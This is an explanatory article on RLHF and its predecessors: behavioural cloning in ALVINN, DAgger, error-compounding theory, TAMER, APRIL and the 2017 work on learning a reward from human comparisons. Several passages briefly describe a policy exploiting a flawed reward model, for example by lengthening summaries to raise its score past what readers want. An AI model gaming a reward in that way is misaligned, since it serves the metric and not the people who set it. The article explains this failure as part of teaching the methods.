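# RLHF compared with behavioural cloning and earlier learning from human preferences

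## The methods being compared

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare two or more outputs and pick the one they prefer. A separate neural network learns to predict their choices, and the system then trains by trial and error to produce outputs that this network rates highly. In 2022 OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, a language model that continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. OpenAI used nearly the same procedure to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

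Every part of the InstructGPT recipe predates it. Engineers were training machines to copy human drivers in the 1980s. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained game-playing programs on human comparisons in 2017, and OpenAI applied the idea to text, mainly to summarising, in 2019 and 2020. Developers have added a good deal to the recipe since 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, last revised November 2026) treats RLHF as one part of a longer sequence of training stages, but still organises the subject around the 2022 version.

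### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network that takes in some text and gives a probability to every possible next token. A token is a whole word or a fragment such as "jump" or "s". The version of OpenAI's GPT-2 used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again on the longer text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) uses the example of "The quick brown fox", after which a good model gives "jumps" a higher probability than any other token. Once "jumps" is added, "over" becomes the most probable. Because each token is drawn at random, the same opening can lead to different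 continuations. RLHF depends on this, since people need different outputs to compare.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens, which is very small. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and equal probability on every token, a model would give Patel's nine-word sentence a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹. In practice, the absolute figure matters much less than whether training has made one text more probable relative to another.

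In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it gives high probability to the text in a huge collection, mostly web pages. The resulting "base model" continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert gave the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" to Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta. It produced the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a treaty on plant varieties and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other further training, named George W. Bush in one sentence, gave the dates of his two terms in a second, and stopped. The further training changed how the model used a fact that both models had.

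Researchers describe that kind of change using a term from reinforcement learning, *policy*, which means a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in a given situation. A language model is a policy if the input counts as the situation and the output as the action. Ziegler and colleagues define the policy's probability for a summary, given an article, as the probability of the article followed by the summary, divided by the probability of the article alone. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes two ways to define an action. The whole output can be a single action, or each token can be an action, with the text so far as the situation. The first definition fits human feedback well because people judge a summary as a whole. But the model generates one token at a time, and a bad early token becomes part of the situation for every later one, so the token-level definition is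 useful too.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". Writing such a summary became the main test bed for the methods compared here. An invented post will do as an example:

> My flatmate and I split the rent evenly, but for three months his girlfriend has been staying five nights a week. She is lovely, she cooks for us, and she pays nothing. The electricity bill has doubled. I raised it once and he said she was a guest. Our lease is up in May and I don't know whether to ask her for a share or just move out.

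A person can summarise this post as "Flatmate's girlfriend has practically moved in and pays nothing. Ask her for a share, or leave in May?" That summary is a demonstration, an example that a person produces to show what the model should do. Developers can train the model on it by raising the probability of each token in the summary, given the post. Patel points out that this is the same training as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and better set of texts. For language models, this method is usually called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Roboticists had long called the same idea behavioural cloning, and *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) describes SFT as "akin to behavior cloning" because the model only imitates data supplied by experts.

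The other thing a person can do is read two summaries and choose. Suppose a model has written these:

> A. My flatmate's girlfriend stays over a lot and she is lovely and cooks for us.
>
> B. Flatmate's girlfriend stays five nights a week for free and our bills have doubled. Should I ask her to pay?

Most readers would choose summary B, which includes the grievance and half of the question but leaves out the lease. That choice is a comparison. It contains at most one bit of information, far less than a demonstration, and does not show what the ideal summary would be. However, it does provide an example of what to avoid, which a demonstration does not. The choice can be useful even if neither summary is good.

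Comparisons also take less effort than demonstrations. Patel mentions this in passing, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, make it one of the main reasons for going beyond SFT. They argue that qualities such as tone or politeness are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and that people find it much easier to choose between two candidates than to write an ideal one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had a stronger reason, which was that humans can't demonstrate some behaviour at all. Nobody can easily steer a simulated robot with many joints and a non-human body through a backflip, but anyone can tell which of two short clips looks more like one. Summaries fall in between, since most people can write one but few can write a good one quickly.

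Ziegler and colleagues showed people four outputs at a time and asked them to pick the best, which spreads the effort of reading the input over more candidates. In early experiments they had asked for numerical scores instead, but found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Tests on artificial tasks also suggested that comparisons were almost as informative as scores.

### Reward, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

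Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The learner acts, receives a number called the reward, and changes its policy so that actions that brought high reward become more likely. Lambert's example is a thermostat with a target of 70°F. It reads the current temperature, switches the heater on or off, and gets a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random, but after many rounds it learns to heat the room when it is cold. No one shows the learner the correct action, which is the basic difference from cloning.

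With a language model, the program samples a summary of the post, obtains a reward for it, adjusts the network slightly to make the tokens of high-reward summaries more probable, and repeats this many times. The model trains only on outputs sampled from its current version, which researchers call on-policy data. The usual algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy.

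Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output. A video game supplies one, but a summary doesn't come with a score. Before 2019, researchers who trained summarisers by reinforcement learning mostly used a formula, typically ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Christiano and colleagues considered having a person rate every output during training, but reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, and rating all of it would take far too much of people's time. Instead, they collected a modest number of human comparisons between outputs and trained a network, called the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes an input and an output and returns a single score, and it can do this millions of times without a person present. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons only provide information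 about differences in reward, so a summary's score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other summaries.

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for the people whose choices it predicts, and it is least reliable on outputs unlike any they judged. RLHF therefore normally keeps the policy close to its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number for how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero when the two are identical, and it grows fastest when the new policy gives high probability to something the old one gave very little. If, at some point in the flatmate summary, the starting model divides its probability equally between "girlfriend" and "partner", and training moves the split to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence at that point is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). If the starting model had given "girlfriend" only 1 per cent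 and training raised it to 90, the divergence would be about 3.8.

The KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. The larger the multiple, the closer the policy stays to the starting model and the less it can change to raise its score. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep passages coherent and on topic in some experiments where people judged only style.

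### The three stages of RLHF

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined these pieces into a three-stage pipeline in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. Applied to Reddit posts, the pipeline would run as follows.

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write summaries of a set of posts. Developers train a pretrained model on these demonstrations, and the result is a policy that writes passable summaries.
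2. **Reward modelling.** The policy from the previous stage writes several summaries of each post, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second network on the comparisons, usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that gives a single number. The result is a scorer. It writes nothing.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The only new data are posts, with no human labels at all. The fine-tuned policy writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the policy to score higher, minus the KL penalty. What comes out is the finished summariser.

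The fine-tuned model therefore generates most of the outputs that people compare, serves as the starting point for reinforcement learning, and is the fixed reference from which the KL penalty measures distance. A weak model at the first stage would affect both later stages. Developers can also repeat those stages, collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs and training a new reward model on them, although Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from the supervised models.

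### What counts as RLHF

OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work already used RLHF, although popular accounts can give the impression that the method began with InstructGPT in 2022. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* lists four steps: train an initial summariser, assemble human comparisons, train a reward model on them, and fine-tune the summariser by reinforcement learning. This is the same pipeline as InstructGPT's, with data collection counted as a separate step. In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues write that their method follows the 2019 and 2020 papers, and they call their work "a direct application of RLHF" to a broad range of language tasks. The range of tasks grew in 2022 because one model now had to handle whatever users typed, and summarising was a small part of that.

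Some authors use "RLHF" for the whole pipeline, while Liu and colleagues use "two-stage RLHF" for the reward model and the reinforcement learning, with SFT as a preliminary. The narrower usage is more helpful because SFT on demonstrations is optional. Christiano and colleagues trained their game players and simulated robots from comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues started reinforcement learning for summaries directly from a pretrained model. A method is RLHF if it optimises a policy against a reward learned from human judgements.

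"RLHF" and "the summarisation method of 2020" are two uses of the same method. The method itself differs from behavioural cloning, which learns from people but has no reward, and from reinforcement learning on ROUGE, which rewards outputs that no person has judged. A summary can score well on ROUGE by sharing many words with the reference and still miss the point of the post.

### Four questions to ask of each method

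The methods differ in what people must supply, which may be finished examples, choices between outputs, or only a formula. The cost per item varies widely. It also matters who the people are. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labelers and researchers.

Behavioural cloning trains a policy directly on demonstrations. RLHF first trains a reward model on comparisons, then uses it to train the policy. The reward model can score outputs that no person has reviewed, though its scores may be wrong.

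A model that perfectly copied the people who wrote its demonstrations would write only as well as they do. Training on human comparisons seems to raise this limit to the best writing people can recognise, although how much higher that is must be tested by experiment.

A cloned policy can fail when a small mistake takes it into a situation that no demonstrator was ever in, leaving it with no example to copy. A policy trained on a reward fails when it earns a high reward for the wrong behaviour. For example, if the people who chose between summaries slightly favoured longer ones, the reward model will give longer summaries higher scores, and the policy can keep raising its score by adding detail well after any reader would have preferred it to stop.

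## Copying demonstrations: behavioural cloning, 1989 to 2019

### ALVINN

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a neural network that steered a modified Chevrolet van from camera images of the road. He trained the first version, described in *ALVINN* (1989), on 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the correct steering direction. It did not learn from a human driver, because Pomerleau expected a large enough set of real road images to be hard to collect. After training, the network drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus.

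Pomerleau hoped to replace the artificial images with real ones taken while a person drove. But he already saw that a person driving accurately would not show the network how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake, which it would need to learn.

Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported that ALVINN could learn to drive in under five minutes by imitating a person, and he described the procedure in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. A program reduced each camera image to 30 by 32 pixels and fed it to a network with 30 output units, which represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The training target was the direction the person was steering at that moment. To supply the missing examples of recovery, the program also shifted every image sideways, seven times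 to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, so that the van appeared off-centre, and adjusted the target direction to match. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, ALVINN could drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour, even on parts of the road it had not encountered in training.

This worked because simple geometry gives both the shifted view and the right correction. For text, no formula turns a good half-written summary into a slightly bad one and also supplies the best way to continue it.

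### The cloning loss

Training by behavioural cloning means adjusting a policy to reduce a number, the loss, that measures how badly it predicts the demonstrations. ALVINN used a squared error between the network's outputs and the target outputs. The usual choice today is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy π gives to the demonstrated output. For an input x and a demonstration y made up of T tokens, the loss is

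−log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

The terms add up to −log π(y | x), the negative log-probability of the whole demonstration. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the SFT objective in this form in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat all next-token prediction, including pretraining, as a special case of behavioural cloning in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

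In the demonstration that began "Flatmate's girlfriend has practically moved in", the token "girlfriend" adds 0.11 to the loss (using natural logarithms) if the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "Flatmate's". A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training lowers the total loss over all the demonstrations.

Each term depends on the tokens that the person wrote earlier, even where the model would have written something else. If the model would have opened with "My landlord", it is still trained only to predict what comes after "Flatmate's". Pomerleau noticed the same problem in the van, where the network learned from situations that a person's driving produced rather than its own.

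### How mistakes compound

In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell formalised the worry about recovery as a theorem, which *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty of at most 1, and a cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's with probability e, averaged over the situations the expert encounters. The policy's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as eT².

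The square appears because e is an error rate averaged over T steps in situations the expert would have met. A policy with that average could make all its errors at the first step, going wrong there with probability eT. If that mistake leads to a situation no demonstration covers, all T steps may go badly, so the expected number of bad steps can reach eT × T, or eT².

For a summary of 48 tokens and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bound is 0.01 × 48², or about 23 bad tokens out of 48. If each mistake affected only the token where it happened, the expected number of bad tokens would be 0.01 × 48 = 0.48. If every token has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the probability that the whole summary has no errors is 0.99⁴⁸, or about 62 per cent.

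The figure of 23 is a worst case. Ross and colleagues also quote Matti Kääriäinen's formula for a milder example, which gives about 8.8 expected mistakes for the same length and error rate, still 18 times the linear figure. In that example there are only two possible symbols, and a wrong one makes the following ones wrong until a second mistake flips the sequence back.

### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It runs in a loop:

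1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on these demonstrations by ordinary cloning.
2. The learner performs the task itself, mistakes included.
3. The expert labels each situation that the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far, and the loop returns to step 2.

Pomerleau had to invent his off-centre images. Here the learner's own mistakes produce them, and the expert supplies the corrections.

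For DAgger, the extra cost is at most about uTe, plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows in proportion to T. With u = 1, uTe is 0.48 in the 48-token example. When the expert cannot recover from a single mistake, u can be as large as T, and DAgger loses its advantage over cloning. The error rate e is also measured differently, on the situations that the learners reach during training. Keeping it at 1 per cent may be harder there than on the expert's tidy examples.

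Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a person providing the steering on a floating track that the kart could fall off. A cloned policy did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly alike. After 15 rounds of about 1,000 labelled images each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so it had never demonstrated what to do when standing next to one.

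In the third test, which is closer to text, the program read handwritten words letter by letter, using its guess for each letter to help identify the next. Cloning, which trained with the previous letter always correct, got 83.6 per cent of letters right, and DAgger got 85.5 per cent. The gain was small, probably because the image of a letter was much more useful for identifying it than the guess for the previous letter.

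DAgger would be tedious with human summarisers, because someone would have to read each awkward half-finished summary and supply the next word, up to 48 times per summary. Recent work on language models mostly uses a stronger model as the expert instead. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software over many turns, with a 30-billion-parameter model as the expert. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the smaller model solved 11.2 per cent of the tasks before this training, 22.9 per cent after cloning and 27.3 per cent after a version of DAgger, so cloning alone achieved most of the improvement.

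DAgger does not always help when cloning fails. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) applied it to two animal-tracking tasks on which cloning scored zero, and it also scored zero. The paper concludes that the tasks were too hard for the model and that compounding errors did not cause the failure. That is plausible, but the test was small, with 50 runs per task in which the expert took only a tenth of the actions.

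### Exposure bias in text

Researchers working on text generation call the same problem exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each token from correct preceding text, but in use it has to continue from its own output. If a summariser writes "My landlord" where the post was about a flatmate, the most natural continuation may be about a landlord too.

Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed a partial fix in 2015 called scheduled sampling, which *SOAR* (2026), a paper on image generation, describes briefly. The training program occasionally replaces a token of the demonstration with one that the model predicted. Unlike DAgger, the method has no expert to say what should follow the replacement. If the person wrote "pays nothing" and the program replaces "pays" with "never", the target for the next token is still "nothing".

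How much exposure bias matters in practice is harder to establish. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares a small model with the larger one it was copying, on 1,000 responses of more than 100 tokens. It adds up the divergence between the two models' predictions token by token, first after correct text and then after the small model's own text. The gap between the two totals widened as the responses got longer. However, it would widen even if the small model's own text increased the divergence by the same amount at every token, so this result doesn't show that errors compound.

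Li and colleagues have more telling evidence from their bug-fixing agent. They measured the divergence between the cloned model and its expert on text the clone had produced. The divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to about 0.126 as cloning continued, so more training on the expert's text eventually made the clone a slightly worse copy on text it had produced itself. With DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

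### Later theory on long outputs

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard theoretical objection to cloning. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that, under certain assumptions, the error bound need not depend on the length of the task.

The older argument starts from an error rate per step and lets the errors fall in the worst possible places. Foster and colleagues start from the whole sequence. Since the logarithmic loss is the negative log-probability of a complete demonstration, minimising it is maximum likelihood estimation over complete sequences. Standard statistical results then limit how far the policy's distribution over sequences can be from the expert's. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the policy's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most

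8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing between, and R is the largest possible total reward. T does not appear.

This is easier to understand when each summary receives a single score between 0 and 1. A policy that departs from the expert somewhere in 38 per cent of its summaries can lose at most 0.38 points on average, wherever the departures occur. The earlier figure of 23 came from counting a separate loss for every token. The chance of departing from the expert at all falls as the number of demonstrations grows, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the summary.

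The result assumes that the learner can represent the expert exactly. The learner must also use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, since otherwise |Π| grows with T and the bound depends on length again. The total reward must not grow with length either. That is reasonable for one overall judgement of a summary, but if every step can earn a point, the bound becomes proportional to T. The result also assumes a deterministic expert, whereas a real writer might summarise the same post differently on another day. For experts who are not deterministic, the shortfall shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. Under the same general conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no method of querying the expert during training, including DAgger, can do better across all problems.

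Experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly supported this. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, lengthening the task from 50 to 500 steps did not widen the gap between clone and expert. On a language task, closing sequences of brackets in the right order, the gap grew with length. They attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complex policy, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length. Summarisers may have the same problem, since longer text is often harder in the same way.

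Later papers have tested what happens when these assumptions fail. Rohatgi and colleagues drop the first, that the model can represent the expert exactly. It fails, for example, when a small network imitates the full range of human writing. They construct cases where the model could approximate the expert well but training on the logarithmic loss finds a worse approximation, and the difference grows with the length of the sequence. They also prove that any loss built up token by token has this defect, even in online methods like DAgger. Other methods could avoid it in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can avoid it completely.

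Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, keep that assumption but make the expert unreliable. At each step, the expert's action is random noise with probability η, and the learner tries to match the expert without the noise. The number of demonstrations that cloning needs then grows roughly as (1 − η)^−(T+2). With 1 per cent noise, this factor is only about 1.7 for a 48-token summary, but it is about 24,000 for a 1,000-token chain of reasoning. If the learner can ask the same noisy expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows no faster than T². This objection to cloning is therefore serious for long outputs but minor for short summaries.

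Compounding error is a worse problem in robotics than in language modelling. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions are continuous quantities, such as joint forces, a clone's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable physical system. Language models choose tokens from a fixed list, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that compounding appears milder in such settings.

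### What the loss leaves out

Even a clone that never drifted would still have weaknesses that come from the loss itself. The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that the demonstrator wrote. Suppose the demonstrator wrote "girlfriend" after "Flatmate's". One model divides its probability equally between "girlfriend" and "partner", and another divides it equally between "girlfriend" and "sister". Both have a loss of 0.69 on that token, although "partner" is a harmless synonym and "sister" is an invented fact.

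This problem would disappear with unlimited data and a perfect model. Some writers would use "partner" and none would use "sister", so the second model would eventually have a higher loss. But real models always assign some probability to the wrong words, and minimising the loss does not particularly steer that probability towards the least harmful ones.

The loss also gives every demonstration the same weight, so a careless summary influences the model as much as an excellent one. Pomerleau already faced this problem in the van, where the driver sometimes briefly steered the wrong way. His program discarded some stored images at random to keep such examples from accumulating. Jiang and colleagues list dependence on the quality of demonstrations among the main drawbacks of SFT, and cite work from 2023 in which a model fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen examples matched much larger models.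 Filtering helps, but someone must judge which demonstrations are good, and that judgement affects training only by determining which ones are kept.

The most important objection to cloning for the later history of RLHF is that it does not train a policy to exceed its demonstrators. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match theirs, so any change from that point raises it, even one that improves on their writing. Foster and colleagues build this limit into their definition of success, which is to come close to the expert's reward, however good or bad the expert is.

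A clone can sometimes do better than its demonstrators. If several writers make different random slips, a model that always outputs the most probable token may avoid most of them, because no single slip is common enough to be the most probable choice. It cannot remove mistakes that the writers share, or find a better style of summary that none of them used. In an experiment with school mathematics problems, Sriraman and colleagues made their expert, a small language model, so random that it solved none of the problems. The clone solved none either. One method that queried the same expert about the attempts of the model being trained did learn to solve some, so the expert's answers contained useful information that cloning failed to extract.

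Another response, inverse reinforcement learning, uses demonstrations to infer the reward the expert was pursuing. A policy trained on that reward could then outperform the expert.

### In favour of cloning

Cloning remained popular through all of this because it takes little effort and usually works. Foster and colleagues point out that it needs no exploration and often trains much more stably than reinforcement learning. The developer collects the data once, and training then needs no new model outputs or labels.

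Each demonstration also supplies a target for every token, while reinforcement learning may provide only one number for an entire attempt. This difference matters most when a model is still weak. In the bug-fixing experiments, Li and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the software's tests. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score only from 11.2 to 11.6 per cent, while cloning reached 22.9 per cent. The comparison is uneven because the reinforcement learning run used 293 tasks and cloning drew on a pool of 2,338. Still, a model that fails nearly every task rarely receives a reward to learn from, but it can learn by copying successful attempts.

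A cloned policy also has no reward to exploit. It may write summaries that are too long, but training does not reward it for making them even longer. The most likely cause is long-winded demonstrations, which developers can check for by reading them before training begins. In reinforcement learning, developers cannot read the rewarded outputs in advance because the policy writes them during training.

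## Learning a reward from comparisons in games and simulated robots, to 2018

People can judge some behaviours that they cannot demonstrate, such as a simulated backflip. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that flying a helicopter takes an expert even in simulation. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, consider robot swarms. An engineer may know what the swarm should achieve together without knowing what each robot should do, and so has nothing to demonstrate and no obvious reward to write down.

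### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning also uses demonstrations, but its goal, as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. For example, the method might infer from a driver who slows down before every junction that collisions carry a negative reward. A policy trained on that reward could then slow down in places where no driver had demonstrated it.

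Many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits any behaviour and is useless for training. This ambiguity may not matter much for imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm's policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. The ambiguity matters more for a policy meant to surpass the expert, because its behaviour beyond the demonstrations depends on which of the fitting rewards the algorithm picked.

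Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that the algorithm must assume some model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, and that the true relationship is very complex. If a driver brakes late because they are tired, an algorithm that assumes optimal driving will infer that the driver likes braking late. Inverse reinforcement learning also still needs demonstrations, so it does not help with the swarm.

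### Ratings and rankings before 2017

Knox and Stone had people watch a program play a game and press one key for approval or another for disapproval. Their system, TAMER, fits a model that predicts the trainer's feedback on each possible action, then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. Unlike reinforcement learning, which adds up future reward, TAMER uses only the predicted feedback on the current action, because Knox and Stone assumed that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's long-term effects before pressing a key.

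Nine people trained programs to play Tetris this way. By the third game the programs cleared about 66 lines on average, while none of the four published methods in the comparison had cleared more than 5 by that point. After 3,000 games, however, a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further.

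A trainer giving live ratings may be too slow to rate single actions. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier. They also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the program improves and so praise the same move less. Asking trainers which of two recorded attempts is better avoids the timing problem and probably reduces the change in standards.

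TAMER provides early evidence that judges can train a policy to outperform them. The survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 experiment with a deep-network version of TAMER in which the human trainers also performed the task themselves. The trained program performed better than its trainers.

Akrour and colleagues replaced ratings with rankings, first in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011) and then in APRIL. The robot makes a complete attempt, and an expert decides whether it beats the best attempt so far. The program fits a simple scoring function to these answers and uses it to choose the next policy to try. APRIL also takes into account how useful the expert's next answer is likely to be. In tests on Mountain Car and a simulated cancer treatment problem, APRIL needed about 15 rankings to match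 an inverse reinforcement learning program that had received an expert's demonstration. Both tests used a formula in place of the expert, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work with people's less consistent rankings.

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) replaced full attempts with brief clips, which are easier to judge. The program inferred the expert's policy directly, without learning a reward, and the expert was again simulated. On Mountain Car, matching the results of 50 well-chosen comparisons took more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often looked nearly identical. But on two of the four test problems, careful selection barely helped.

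### The loop in the 2017 paper

Christiano and colleagues kept the short clips and used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model. Their method runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulator, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from the current reward model.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's recent behaviour and sends them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell".
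3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far, leaving out the "can't tell" answers.

People first compare clips of an untrained policy moving at random. As the policy improves, they judge its new behaviour, including new mistakes. The rate of new comparisons falls as training goes on. This approach used about a hundred times as many comparisons as the 2012 work by Akrour and colleagues, but less than ten times as much human time, because the clips were short.

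### From choices to a reward

The reward model gives a number to every time step, but a person only chooses between whole clips. To connect the two, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise choices. Let R₁ be the sum of the reward model's numbers over the steps of clip 1, and R₂ the same sum for clip 2. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

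P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

Only the difference between the sums matters, much as the difference between two players' chess ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss. When the person makes a clear choice, this loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the chosen clip. Suppose clip 1 has a total predicted reward of 3 and clip 2 a total of 2. From the gap of 1, the model predicts that people will prefer clip 1 about 73 per cent of the time. If the person chooses clip 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses clip 2, it is −log 0.27, or 1.31. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, so the loss is lowest when the two totals are equal.

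The loss also makes unexpected answers change the model more. In this example, the size of its slope with respect to the gap is 0.27 when the person agrees with the model's prediction and 0.73 when the person disagrees. A single answer does not identify which moment of a clip was good, and it pushes up the reward equally for every step of the preferred clip. But in Pong, for example, the steps where the ball gets past the opponent appear repeatedly in preferred clips, while the steps around them vary. Over thousands of comparisons, the reward model can learn which moments matter.

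People also sometimes press the wrong key. Under the plain formula, a gap of 10 gives the opposite choice almost no probability, so one slip adds about 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. In the example with a gap of 1, the prediction drops from 73 to 71 per cent and the loss for agreement rises from 0.31 to 0.35. With a gap of 10, a slip now adds only about 3 to the loss and hardly changes the model.

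Because only the differences between rewards matter, the rewards have no natural zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled them to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread before using them.

They also trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled outputs. To choose which pairs people would compare, the program drew ten times as many candidates as it needed and kept those on which the reward models' predictions differed most. The researchers call this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

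### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward. They hid the reward from the policy and measured how much of it the policy earned. Contractors supplied most of the comparisons, taking three to five seconds on each. As a benchmark, they also used a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with more true reward.

Eight of the tasks came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and in them simple robots had to walk, swim, reach or balance. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight. Human comparisons were at best as efficient as the simulated rater's and at worst half as efficient. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, the policies did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this was because the learned reward gave high scores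 earlier, to behaviour that usually came before a high reward.

The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons. Policies learned a good deal in most of them, but in Q\*bert the policy trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game where points come from overtaking, training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true score. A car driven at random rarely overtakes, so the true score gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from, but people preferred clips in which the car was at least catching up.

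These results warrant some caution because each human result comes from a single run. The contractors also worked from written criteria, which for the one-legged Hopper robot ranked movement to the right first and height second. The benchmarks therefore tested whether comparisons can convey an already specified goal, which is easier than discovering what people want. The backflip is a better example of a goal without a formula. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, though the researchers gave the feedback themselves and offered videos as the evidence.

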